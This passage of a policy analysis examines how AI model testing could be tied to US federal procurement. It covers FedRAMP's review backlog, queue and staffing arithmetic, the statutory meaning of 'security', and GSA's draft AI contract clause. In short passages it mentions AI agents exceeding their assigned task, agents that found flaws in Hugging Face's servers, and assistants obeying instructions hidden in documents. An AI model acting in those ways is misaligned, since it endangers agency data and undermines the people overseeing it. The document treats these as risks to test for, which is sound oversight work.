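ARI's detailed blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, leaves room for private testers later on. Congress would have to create the proposed system, which would cover only the handful of developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects the government to keep enough expertise to examine these companies but doubts that it can examine all of them continuously as the number of models and risks grows. Private firms would supply the extra capacity in stages.

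| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government | None |
| Two | Government | An accredited firm that the developer chooses |
| Three | An accredited firm that the developer chooses | An accredited firm that the government assigns |

The government would move each subject, such as cyber or biological threats, to the next phase separately, once it had certified that enough accredited firms existed. It could therefore let private firms test hacking skills while keeping the biology tests to itself. In every phase it would carry out some examinations itself, so that its staff could check the firms' work and take over if the market failed. Only the government could accredit a firm or cancel its accreditation.

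Of the three proposals, ARI's has the most developed answer to the payment problem. Developers would pay, but the money would pass through a fund run by the regulator. No testing firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Firms would rotate, and rules would limit people's movement between testing firms and developers. If two firms reached markedly different results on the same developer, the government would investigate, so a firm that went easy on its client could be exposed by the other firm's results. FedRAMP has no equivalent check, because each service normally has one assessor.

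The revenue cap could be hard to apply with so few developers. If the limit were 20 percent, a firm that did no other work would need at least five developers as clients, which might be all of them. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but in a very small market a generous cap would let a firm depend on one developer, and a strict one could leave no firm able to operate. Even in the final phase, the developer would still choose one of its examiners.

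ARI would let private firms check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but never judge whether the framework is good enough. FedRAMP already works roughly this way, since assessors report and officials decide, and its reviewers made their own judgment of GCC High. ARI would add a legal power to act on such judgments, including penalties and, in emergencies, temporary orders to stop using a model, subject to court review. That would address the lack of authority more directly than any change to the testers. Even so, officials might be as reluctant to withdraw a popular AI model as FedRAMP was to refuse GCC High.

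Firms that worked alongside government examiners might get some protection from lawsuits, to encourage them to enter the market. ARI would reduce that protection as the government came to rely on the firms' findings. This is sensible but awkward, because the firms would face the greatest legal risk when the government most needed them to stay.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different funding arrangement. They were responding to a July 14, 2026, proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under government supervision. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND, a security research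 organization that can handle classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would commit both money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

They also want to settle in advance who may see the results. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous capabilities would stay classified. The authorizing official at the benefits office probably has no clearance to see those details and would have to decide whether to accept the chat assistant based on the rating alone.

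## The backlog and what it predicts for model testing

Even a competent, independent test is of little use to an agency if the report arrives after the vendor has replaced the model. FedRAMP has a long history of late decisions, and at the end of 2024 some companies were waiting nearly two years for its final review. In September 2025 it announced that the backlog was gone. This record can help predict how long model tests would take, but only if we separate three waits that people group together as "the backlog".

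The *sponsor wait* is the time a company spends looking for an agency to back its application under Rev5. It can last indefinitely, and a company that gives up may never be counted. The *assessment wait* covers the months in which the company writes its package, fixes problems, and has an assessor and the sponsoring agency examine the service. The *review wait* begins when the finished package reaches FedRAMP's staff and ends with a certification. FedRAMP can shorten only the review wait by working faster.

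According to FedRAMP (2025), a new company in late 2024 could expect the process to take two to three years once it had found a sponsor. The review wait took up more than one of those years, and sometimes almost two. That leaves roughly a year for the assessment wait.

### The record up to 2024

FedRAMP certified a little more than 350 cloud services in its first 13 years, or about 27 a year. Agencies' use of those services grew much faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies for *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) and found that the authorizations they had granted through FedRAMP rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. Each authorization was one agency's decision to use a service, so a single popular email system could account for twenty of them.

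The same audit found that 15 of the 24 agencies did not always use the program, and one agency reported 90 cloud services outside it. Almost half of the agencies said FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but participants still had trouble finding the resources to comply.

Growth in authorizations then slowed to about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), compared with 137 percent in the two years before. Some agencies were still using services that FedRAMP had not certified. Agencies and companies told the auditors that others in the process were slow to respond, and some companies had submitted incomplete documents, as ExecutiveGov reported.

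GAO collected widely varying estimates of what a certification cost and concluded that the actual costs were unclear. Congress had already tried to fix this in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that companies report what they spend on assessors, according to Wiley Rein's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (2026). The program had therefore run for 14 years without reliable figures for what certification cost. A model-testing program could avoid this by recording the hours and cost of every test from the start.

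By late 2024 nearly 90 services were waiting for final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 in the coming year. It later put the backlog at more than 100. Part of the cause was a decision about the program's structure. The Joint Authorization Board, which had long certified some services without an individual agency as sponsor, stopped work nearly a year before FedRAMP had a replacement. Congresswoman Nancy Mace complained in September 2024 that this left companies that had invested in the old route "in limbo".

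### How FedRAMP cleared the final review

In December 2024 FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff onto the backlog. The FedRAMP Board also changed the aim of the review from eliminating all risk to making sure agencies had the information to judge the risk for themselves.

By July 2025, FedRAMP had certified 114 services in fiscal 2025, more than double the total for all of fiscal 2024, according to GSA (2025). It finished the year with 144, of which 131 came through Rev5 and 13 through the 20x pilot. FedRAMP's timeline describes this as "the elimination of the FedRAMP authorization backlog". In a more detailed announcement in September 2025, FedRAMP said it had eliminated the Rev5 backlog and cut final review to under 30 days. Both claims cover only the wait for review, not the earlier stages of authorization.

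The claim about the review wait holds up well. FedRAMP's *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)* reported in January 2026 that fewer than ten services had been in final review at any one time in the previous few months.

FedRAMP did this while losing most of its staff and half its money. Its budget was about $24 million in fiscal 2024, including roughly $6 million in temporary pandemic relief funds, according to its public roadmap. It was due to receive $22 million in fiscal 2025, but GSA cut that to about $11 million partway through the year, and the plan for fiscal 2026 was $10 million. FedRAMP stopped nearly all spending except on staff. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) also reported that the program had 80 people in January 2025, 20 in July and 28 by the end of September, with a goal of 43 for the next year.

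The budget came to more than $420,000 per new certification in fiscal 2024 and about $76,000 in fiscal 2025. This comparison is crude because the budget also paid for other work, including a software platform that FedRAMP expected to fail, but the gap is far too large for accounting to explain.

There are several possible explanations for the faster reviews, and they would have different implications for model testing.

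The new 20x rules can explain only a small share of the 144 certifications. The 20x pilot produced 13 of them, and the improvements that FedRAMP planned to carry over from 20x to Rev5 were mostly still in testing when the year ended.

Reassigning staff probably explains much of the burst in the winter and spring, when FedRAMP still had a large team. It does not explain why the queue stayed short afterward. By October 2025, according to the roadmap, the team responsible for Rev5 had nine people and some help from the 20x team.

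The narrower review fits the later months better. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (2023), which advises GSA on FedRAMP, had predicted the problem that this review solved. The member wrote that FedRAMP's program office had repeatedly said it could not accept risk, and that unless it could, it would "default to zero risk", which no service can reach. A reviewer who has to remove all risk can always ask another question, but the narrower review can end once the reviewer confirms that an agency can make an informed decision.

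The queue also shrank because fewer companies joined it. In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP certified 131 services under Rev5, but only 77 new ones reached the "In Process" stage. At least 54 of the 131, about two in five, were therefore cases from earlier years. The share was probably higher, because some of the 77 were likely still unfinished when the year ended. FedRAMP could clear the old cases only once, so the pace of certification had to fall when they ran out.

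The narrower review and the fall in new applicants probably did the most to keep the queue short, but FedRAMP has not published the monthly figures that could confirm or refute this.

### Why FedRAMP still proposed a path without sponsors

Four months after announcing the end of the backlog, FedRAMP wrote in its January 2026 proposal that finding a sponsor had for many years been "the single biggest challenge" for companies and had become harder. Agencies' security offices had unexpectedly lost funding and staff, and some companies had lost their sponsors.

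The proposal also explains why agencies are reluctant to sponsor cloud services. Under the older process, a first authorization might cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars, and monitoring could cost tens of thousands more. The sponsor pays most of this, while every later agency benefits. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other agencies' work.

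A member of the advisory committee described the resulting circular requirement in 2023, saying that agencies have to use a FedRAMP-certified product, but the certified product "can't exist until an agency uses it". In 2026, FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, told an industry event that sponsorship was a barrier for many companies because it was "a fairly large lift" for the first agency, FedTech reported.

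By then FedRAMP could handle more work than agencies were sending it. It estimated it could certify 40 to 50 Rev5 services without sponsors during 2026. The bottleneck had moved from FedRAMP's review back to the search for a sponsor, and a count of packages in final review does not include services still at that stage.

FedRAMP then narrowed the offer. *FedRAMP Proposes Program Certification Framework for Cloud Providers* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the sponsor-free route to Classes B and C under Rev5 would be limited to companies that had already made substantial progress, for example by completing a full assessment between January 2025 and March 2026. That route opened on August 10, 2026. The 20x path never had sponsors, and FedRAMP intends to eventually grant every initial certification itself.

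This removes the sponsor wait and moves the sponsor's work to FedRAMP. If that work cost $200,000 per service, handling the 131 Rev5 certifications of fiscal 2025 would have cost about $26 million, more than FedRAMP's peak budget. FedRAMP is relying on 20x to cut the cost to a small fraction of that. If the savings fall short, the review wait could return.

The January proposal included several measures to keep the new queue short. FedRAMP would refuse applications at the highest levels, because each takes as much effort as three to five others. A company that left out information on more than ten requirements would have to wait three months before reapplying, and its assessor would lose its "trusted" status for a year. These measures make the company and its assessor more responsible for submitting a complete file.

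### The queue arithmetic

A simple formula connects the length of a queue to the wait:

> wait in months = items in the queue ÷ items completed per month

If 30 packages are waiting and reviewers finish 10 a month, a new arrival will wait about three months. This calculation, a version of Little's law, works for long-run averages when the size of the queue is fairly stable and every package in it is ready for review.

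Dividing FedRAMP's backlog by its monthly completion rate gives waits close to those reported. In late 2024, about 90 services were waiting and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 a year, or 4.2 a month. That gives a wait of nearly 22 months, which matches the reviews that were approaching two years. At the end of 2025, fewer than 10 services were in the queue. At the fiscal 2025 average of about 11 Rev5 certifications a month, the wait would be less than a month, in line with the 30 days FedRAMP claimed.

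The formula also shows why cutting the budget did not have to lengthen the wait. A smaller staff can keep a queue short if each review takes much less time or fewer packages arrive.

### Nearly 100 products in November 2026

Will reported that nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process by the start of November 2026. FedRAMP had completed eight full certifications under the new rules, with seven at Class A, one at Class C, and none at Class B or D. Applications for Class A had been open for three months, so FedRAMP was finishing about 2.7 certifications a month. The formula gives a wait of just over three years.

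Other reasonable assumptions about FedRAMP's pace give very different answers.

| Completions per month | Where the figure comes from | Wait for 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Eight full 20x certifications, August to early November 2026 | About 3 years |
| 3.3 to 4.2 | FedRAMP's estimate of 40 to 50 sponsor-free Rev5 certifications in 2026 | 2 to 2½ years |
| 12 | All 144 certifications in fiscal 2025 | About 8 months |

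None of these is a forecast. Most of the 100 products are not waiting for FedRAMP. A company enters the count when it files a listing form and starts work, and FedRAMP received nearly 30 such forms in July 2026, before applications opened. Many of these companies are probably still writing scripts or waiting for an assessor, so they belong to the assessment wait. The relevant number would be the complete packages awaiting FedRAMP's review.

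The completion rate is also unreliable because the process is so new. FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and granted its first Class A certification more than 17 months later, in late August 2026 at the earliest. A few certifications in the first ten weeks are weak evidence of the pace a year later.

Other errors make the estimates too optimistic. Providers are supposed to move up from Class A, so most of the successful ones will return to FedRAMP as new work after being counted as completions. About 26 services also hold pilot certifications that predate the new rules, and some may need further review. The fastest row in the table is also optimistic because sponsors had already examined the Rev5 packages that FedRAMP approved in fiscal 2025.

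FedRAMP aims to cover thousands of products, but even at its fastest pace of 144 a year, it would need about 14 years to add 2,000.

### How many teams model tests would need

The same arithmetic applies to model tests, but nobody has a record like FedRAMP's to draw the numbers from. The estimate below uses assumptions instead, which readers can replace with their own.

- Six developers each release four models a year that need testing, which makes 24 models.
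- One test of one subject, such as cyber capabilities, takes four weeks. This is about the longest test that fits into the 30-day access period in federal policy.
- A team tests one model at a time and works 48 weeks a year, so it completes 12 tests.

Two teams could then cover cyber tests for all 24 models. Adding biology and chemistry would make 72 tests a year and require six teams. If the condition instead covered all 1,800 models on Microsoft's government platform, testing them in just one subject would require 150 teams. The threshold for which models need a test therefore matters more than any other assumption.

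The cost would be significant but not enormous. The staffing plan in the FAS proposal implies that each cyber evaluation would take 1 to 1.3 staff-years. At that rate, 72 tests would need 72 to 96 people, about as many as FedRAMP had at its peak and roughly three times as many as it had in September 2025. At about $1.5 million per evaluation, the tests would cost around $108 million a year, more than ten times FedRAMP's fiscal 2026 budget. Biology and chemistry tests might cost more or less than cyber tests.

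These figures assume that models arrive evenly through the year, which they will not. Suppose four developers each release a model in the same two weeks and there are two teams. Each team tests one model immediately and starts a second four weeks later, so two of the four models finish after eight weeks and miss the 30-day deadline. Four teams would meet the deadline, even though two are enough for the year as a whole.

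Queueing theory gives a general version of this point. For one team, if models arrive at random times and every test takes equally long, the average wait before a test starts is:

> wait = test length × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of the team's time spent on testing. With four-week tests, the wait grows very quickly as the team gets busy.

| Models per team per year | Share of time in use | Average wait before the test starts |
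|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 weeks |
| 9 | 75% | 6 weeks |
| 11 | 92% | 22 weeks |

A team that looks efficient in a budget would therefore be too slow to test models on a deadline. To keep the wait short, testers would need to be idle for a good part of the year, which is hard to defend to the people who set budgets.

Shorter tests would help more than extra staff. If a test took two weeks, a team with 12 models a year would be busy half the time, and a model would wait one week on average and finish testing after three. FedRAMP got a similar gain by narrowing its review. But testers with two weeks may miss things they would have found in four, especially when the model's developer is still learning how to get the model to perform at its best.

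### Results that expire

A cloud service usually outlasts its review. A payroll company that faced a two-year wait for FedRAMP certification in 2024 still had much the same tool to sell at the end, and the certification then lasted as long as the company kept meeting FedRAMP's requirements.

A model can be replaced before its test result arrives. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-5.5 about 13 weeks after opening its federal service with that model. If that interval is typical and models join the testing queue only at release, a model that waits six weeks and takes four weeks to test has a result in week 10, which leaves agencies three weeks to use it before the model is replaced. If the model waits 22 weeks, the result arrives in week 26, around the time of the second replacement.

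Testing before release would help a lot. A team that received the model 30 days before release and started at once would finish on about the day agencies got access. Any wait for a team would push the finish past that day, so early access does not remove the need for spare teams.

Quick replacement also changes what a backlog looks like. FedRAMP's queue grew because companies stayed in it, sometimes for years. In a queue of models, each new release would replace the older one from the same developer, because nobody would spend four weeks testing a model that agencies can no longer buy. With six developers, the queue could never hold more than six models in each subject. If one team tested 12 of the 24 models a year, the other 12 would go untested, but the queue would stay short. A program that reported only the length of its queue could claim to have no serious backlog while agencies used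 untested models half the time. A much better figure to publish would be the share of models in agency use that have a current result.

### Which of FedRAMP's delays would carry over

FedRAMP's biggest problem, the number of companies it had to review, mostly would not recur in model testing. A testing condition limited to the most capable models would cover a handful of developers, while FedRAMP had to deal with hundreds of applicants, each with its own systems and its own authorization package.

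Only newcomers would face a wait like the one for a FedRAMP sponsor. OpenAI does not need an agency to request a test for it. But if testers had to choose which smaller developers to test first, they would probably favor models that agencies wanted, and agencies could hardly show demand for a model they were not allowed to buy. This is the same circular problem the advisory committee member described, with a testing body in place of the sponsor.

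In model testing, the equivalent of FedRAMP's incomplete files would be incomplete access. A developer might deliver a model late, or a version with some safeguards still on, and the testers would lose days sorting it out. FedRAMP's proposed penalty, a wait of up to three months before a company can reapply, would be much harsher for a model, since its replacement might be out by then.

FedRAMP's reviews of changes to existing services are the closest match to model testing. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in 2023 that FedRAMP often took 4 to 12 months to approve a significant change to a certified product. Every new model is a change of this kind, and most would be replaced before a review of that length ended. FedRAMP solved its delays by requiring notice of changes instead of approval, but a testing requirement could not do the same without giving up the test.

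A model testing program could not copy FedRAMP's narrower review either, at least not in the same way. FedRAMP could stop looking for every remaining risk because an assessor and a sponsoring agency had already examined the service. No one outside the company has examined a model before its first outside test, so anything the testers skip may get no outside check.

The advisory committee's warning about zero risk would apply more strongly to model testing, because without an agreed pass mark, a tester who worries about missing something can always run another experiment. A fixed testing period, such as the 30 days in federal policy, is a crude but effective way to end the test.

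FedRAMP's funding and staffing problems would also carry over to model testing, and short-lived models would make them worse. FedRAMP named hiring and keeping qualified people as its biggest risk for fiscal 2026, and its budget fell by half in the middle of a year. The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 then stopped much of its work for six weeks. A cloud company could wait out the shutdown and apply again. But for a model with a 13-week life, six weeks is nearly half the time a test result is useful, and developers would have no reason to delay releases until the government reopened.

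## Where a testing condition could be attached, and by whose authority

To enforce a model testing requirement, an official would need the legal power to reject a vendor that refused the test. FedRAMP's powers come from the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. Whether those powers cover model tests depends mostly on the meaning of "security", which Congress left out of the Act's list of definitions.

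### The argument from the Act

Someone who thinks GSA can already require model tests through FedRAMP could argue as follows, using the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*:

1. Congress created FedRAMP for the "security assessment and authorization" of cloud services that process unclassified information.
2. GSA may set criteria for certification if they are consistent with OMB's guidance, and the FedRAMP Board may set requirements if they are consistent with NIST's standards and guidelines.
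3. An AI model's dangerous capabilities are part of the security of the cloud service that sells access to it.
4. GSA and the Board may therefore require a model test before FedRAMP certifies an AI service.

The premises about what Congress created and who sets the requirements closely follow the statute's wording. A vendor's lawyers would attack the claim that dangerous capabilities are a security matter.

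On the narrow reading, "security" means protecting the government's information and the systems that hold it. Most of the surrounding text supports this reading. The Act takes some of its definitions from FISMA, the law on agencies' information security. In the U.S. Code, Congress calls for Board members who know about cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy, risk management, and anything else OMB thinks would help them authorize cloud services securely.

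OMB took the same view in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), the memorandum from its director that GSA has to follow. The memorandum describes FedRAMP as an information security program whose assessments should ensure the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of cloud services. These terms mean roughly that outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can tamper with it, and staff can reach it when they need it. A model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent does not threaten any of these properties.

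Another phrase in the Act favors the narrow reading. The Act requires agencies to promote cloud services that meet FedRAMP's security requirements "and other risk-based performance requirements" that OMB sets. Congress evidently expected some requirements on cloud products to fall outside FedRAMP's security requirements, and a limit on what a model can do looks like one of them.

The statute's wording gives the broad reading little support. That reading relies on Congress having written "security assessment" rather than "information security assessment", and on the assessment covering the product, which for an AI service includes the model. It also relies on the definition of assessors as firms that carry out "conformity assessments" of cloud products, which doesn't mention security. Other provisions tell GSA to judge whether existing requirements are good enough to establish where a service's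 software came from, and let it take any other actions it finds necessary to carry out FedRAMP. The power to take other actions, for example, only lets GSA run the program that Congress defined, not enlarge it.

A more practical argument for the broad reading is that an agency may connect a model to its email, files and internal tools, where the model's abilities could threaten the agency's own data. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's servers, and an agent inside a federal network might do the same there. OMB wants FedRAMP to choose controls by analyzing threats that include insiders and "errors of omission and commission", and an agent that exceeds its assigned task resembles both. On this view, a test of hacking ability is an ordinary security test because it estimates how much damage something inside the boundary could do.

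This argument supports testing models for hacking ability and a tendency to disobey instructions, though it is weaker for a chat assistant with no access to other systems. It does very little to justify chemistry and biology tests, because a recipe for a toxin does not harm the agency's files. GSA would therefore have a decent case for requiring cyber tests of AI agents but a poor one for requiring a DualChem score. The courts would decide, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

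### What GSA could do alone

According to FedRAMP, GSA's Administrator has delegated the Act's powers to the FedRAMP director, and OMB's director has delegated his to the Federal Chief Information Officer. So in practice, the two delegates and the FedRAMP Board could settle much of what Congress left open.

Even if its authority is read narrowly, FedRAMP could require tests of tendencies that endanger federal data, such as how often an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document. But if FedRAMP denied certification for lack of a capability test, the vendor could argue that GSA had exceeded its authority.

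On the broad reading, FedRAMP could propose a capability test, but its criteria would have to be consistent with OMB's guidance. OMB would probably have to revise the 2024 memorandum first, because it describes the assessments in terms of data protection. NIST's standards would be less of an obstacle, since CAISI is part of NIST. If NIST published CAISI's test methods as guidelines, the Board could cite them.

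The broad reading could also make it harder for agencies to require tougher tests, which its supporters may not expect. If a model test counted as part of the assessment in a certified package, the presumption of adequacy would cover the test too, and an agency head would have to find a "demonstrable need" before the agency could ask for a harder one. On the narrow reading, the presumption would not cover model tests, so agencies would be freer to set their own, although FedRAMP's 2026 limits on asking certified providers for extra material might still restrict them.

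### Six routes

GSA does not have to rely on its FedRAMP powers, because there are several other places to attach a testing condition.

| Route | Who decides | Public notice | Vendors it reaches | What happens if a vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Act | Congress and the president | The ordinary legislative process | Any that Congress names | Whatever Congress provides, such as denial of certification |
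| OMB memorandum | OMB, after consulting GSA and Homeland Security | None that the Act requires | Every vendor whose service the memorandum covers | Agencies may not use the service |
| FedRAMP's rules | FedRAMP Board and director | Public comment | Providers that seek or hold certification | FedRAMP denies or withdraws certification |
| Fast-track criteria | GSA, after consulting the Board and the CIO Council | Publication on FedRAMP's website | Vendors that want priority | The vendor waits in the ordinary queue |
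| GSA contract clause | GSA | Public comment, judging by its recent draft | Vendors on GSA's government-wide contracts, and their suppliers | The vendor loses the contract, or agencies suspend use |
| An agency's ATO | The agency's authorizing official | None | Vendors that want to sell to that agency | That agency does not use the service |

**Amending the Act.** Congress could end the argument about "security" with one sentence, and it has a reason to reopen the Act soon. The FedRAMP sections drop out of the U.S. Code five years after enactment, on December 23, 2027. (MeriTalk gives the deadline as the end of fiscal year 2027, which would be nearly three months earlier, but FedRAMP's copy of the Act confirms the five years.)

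At an industry conference on July 23, 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, described the renewal as something Congress was still drafting. He wanted lawmakers to check whether FedRAMP can recruit and keep technical staff, to judge the program by results instead of the number of certifications, and to require it by law to consult industry regularly. He also wanted the law to keep up with changing technology. MeriTalk's account of his speech mentions neither AI model tests nor a specific bill.

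Adding a testing condition to the renewal would be convenient, but a dispute over AI could hold up the bill until the Act lapsed. Simply extending the deadline would be safer but would leave the meaning of "security" unsettled. If Congress let the Act lapse, OMB could probably continue FedRAMP under its separate FISMA powers. But FedRAMP could no longer cite the Act's language on certification criteria to defend a testing rule, however courts would have read that language.

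Under existing law, OMB has more room than GSA to attach a testing condition, which it could do by memorandum. It could avoid the argument about whether model tests count as "security" by calling them one of the "other risk-based performance requirements". But Congress only told agencies to promote services that meet those requirements, and did not forbid the rest. OMB can also give FedRAMP additional responsibilities, but only to accelerate the adoption of secure cloud services, and a test that delays a new model fits that purpose poorly. OMB's FISMA powers might supply the authority for tests that bear on agencies' own security.

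A memorandum would bind agencies, not companies, so a developer that objected to testing could give up its federal customers, which could leave agencies with few suppliers. Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency may make FedRAMP certification a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors are certified for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. OMB would have similar concerns about competition under a testing condition if only two or three developers had current test results.

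OMB can also withdraw a memorandum about as easily as it issues one. It once had agencies collect attestations from software makers about how securely they developed their products. The government narrowed that system, extended its deadlines and then rescinded it, according to *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a filing by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group. The current White House would also have to reconcile a testing mandate with Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing of models.

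FedRAMP could propose adding an indicator for model tests, like the ones drafted earlier, to its own rules through the public comment process that the Act requires. FedRAMP says it uses this process regularly and released six proposals for comment on January 13, 2026.

The bigger difficulty is that such a rule could contradict OMB policy. OMB's 2024 memorandum directs FedRAMP to let providers change their services at their own pace, generally without advance approval for each change. Holding back every new model until it was tested would do the opposite. OMB also wants agencies to use the same services as commercial customers and discourages versions built only for the government. A vendor that kept an older, tested model running for agencies after its other customers had moved on would be maintaining such a version. FedRAMP could avoid this conflict by requiring notice and a later test,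 but agencies would be using an untested model in the meantime.

OMB's guidance mentions "red team" assessments. AI developers often use the term for attempts to get dangerous behavior out of a model, but OMB uses NIST's definition, in which a red team imitates an adversary attacking an organization's defenses. FedRAMP could therefore arrange for experts to try to break into a chat service, but this passage gives it little support for testing whether the model could break into other systems.

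The FedRAMP director can, with the Board's approval, open a special review of a service that is already certified, and this requires no new rule. A working group of officials from several agencies examines the provider and may recommend changes that it must make to stay certified. Such a review would suit an event like the Hugging Face break-in better than routine testing of each new model.

Any FedRAMP rule would also miss models that agencies run themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can download them and run the model on its own computers, with no cloud provider and no FedRAMP certification.

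The criteria for fast-track priority are probably the easiest to change legally. The Act requires GSA to publish them and to consult the Board and the CIO Council, but the provision, in FedRAMP's copy of the text, doesn't limit them to security. GSA's 2025 criteria already go beyond security.

A testing condition tied to prioritization is weak because a vendor that refuses a test loses only its place in line. GSA might argue that it can decline to select an untested service, since the Act describes criteria for "prioritizing and selecting" services to certify. A court would probably reject that argument, because Congress dealt with eligibility for certification in a separate provision.

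**An agency's ATO.** An authorizing official can turn down a product without anyone's permission and can weigh how its model behaves. Asking a certified vendor for a new test is harder, because the agency must have a demonstrable need for it. OMB's example is a specific legal requirement that applies to the agency's use of the system. OMB also says that certification does not replace the government's other requirements, so an agency could try to rely on federal AI policy to justify the test.

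If every agency demanded its own test, the duplicate reviews that FedRAMP was created to reduce would return. A developer might satisfy all of the agencies with one report from CAISI, but the officials who would read it are already short of time. According to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, Walkinshaw said that certified products can still wait because an agency has too few people to review the package and issue an ATO.

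### GSA's draft contract clause

A contract clause avoids the dispute over "security" because GSA would set terms as a buyer instead of interpreting FedRAMP's statute. In 2026 GSA drafted a clause that included some testing.

It released the draft on March 6, planning to add it to Multiple Award Schedule contracts at their next update. GSA took comments through the process for updating the Schedule and not through formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would have had these rights:

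- It could run automated tests on a vendor's AI system at any time, using its own benchmarks. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chose. The vendor had to provide the means to run them but had no right to see the questions.
- Before withdrawing a model, a vendor had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to its successor for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 days if it was a minor one.
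- A vendor had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safeguards.
- The government could suspend use of a system until the vendor fixed performance problems.

An agency placing an order could negotiate changes to the terms on new models, but not to the testing and suspension rights.

The overlap between old and new models would have improved on FedRAMP's rules, which let a provider announce a new model up to ten business days after the change. Thirty days would be enough for the four-week test assumed in the earlier staffing estimate, if the testers started at once.

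Under the testing right, the government could test the system only "as deployed and configured for government users", which means with the product's filters on. It could find out whether the benefits office's chat assistant refuses to help write malware, but not how good the underlying model is at writing it. GSA would also have been testing a product it had already bought, whereas a testing condition would require an outside body to examine the model before agencies could buy it.

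The draft also required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA could therefore have measured a model's safety while prohibiting some of the refusals that made it safe.

### Objections to the draft

According to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026), the license drew much of the criticism, including from industry groups that warned it could lead to misuse. On April 3, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Protect Democracy filed joint comments arguing that the terms would force vendors "to remove even more safeguards" and discourage responsible companies from working with the government (EFF, 2026). In a separate EFF post,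 *Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, McSherry (2026) wrote that GSA should start over.

In the same post, EFF supported some conditions on government purchasing, arguing that governments should direct money to projects that serve the public and withhold it from contractors with inadequate security. Requiring vendors to have their models tested would raise different questions from requiring them to drop their own limits on use.

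The Foundation for American Innovation was more worried about supply. It supported GSA's aims on security, data protection and human oversight, but argued that the draft tried to solve too many problems with one set of terms. It warned that vendors might have to build a separate federal product, which would raise prices, slow updates and drive some companies out of the market. It cited FedRAMP as a warning because the program moved away from federal-only products only after years of delays, burdensome procedures and trouble with sponsors. An earlier filing from the foundation, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was harsher and blamed some of the flaws on "deeper conceptual confusions".

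The foundation wanted GSA to keep a few protections in every contract, such as those for government data, and to leave requirements that depend on how a model is used to individual orders. It also wanted to narrow the provisions on evaluation and model changes, which a testing condition would need most.

This is a good argument against giving every AI product the same behavioral test, because a résumé scanner and a chat assistant can fail in different ways. It is less convincing for capability tests. A model's skill at finding software flaws hardly depends on which agency ordered the model, so retesting it for each order would add little.

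### The June revision

GSA postponed the clause to a later Schedule update and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a rewritten version in the Federal Register on June 17, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The new version applies only when a language model processes government data. It exempts models that are built into common products such as word processors or are incidental to what the agency is buying, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA limited its license to the work described in each contract and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximize use of American models. Vendors do not have to disclose source code or model weights.

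EPIC and its partners called the draft substantially better. They welcomed the removal of the "all lawful purposes" provision and the new safeguards for government data, privacy, confidentiality and interoperability. They still objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", which require contractors to ensure that models are truthful and do not favor "ideological dogmas". They argued that terms such as "objectivity" have no agreed measure and that officials could use them for political ends.

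Crowell & Moring's list of changes does not mention whether the government kept its right to run benchmarks, but it describes a change that would help any future testing condition. The March draft made the main contractor answerable for every company that supplied or ran its AI. The revision divides those companies into four roles and gives each its own terms.

| Role | What the company does |
|---|---|
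| Developer | Designs, trains or offers the underlying model |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model on cloud infrastructure |
| System integrator | Adapts the model for a particular use, for example with instructions and filters |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished product to agencies |

A testing condition could use these roles to put the duty on the company able to meet it. Perplexity can sell agencies a product that uses Claude, but it cannot give testers a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic can, and GSA could require Perplexity to pass that obligation down to Anthropic as the developer. FedRAMP has no equally direct way to reach a developer whose model is used in another company's service.

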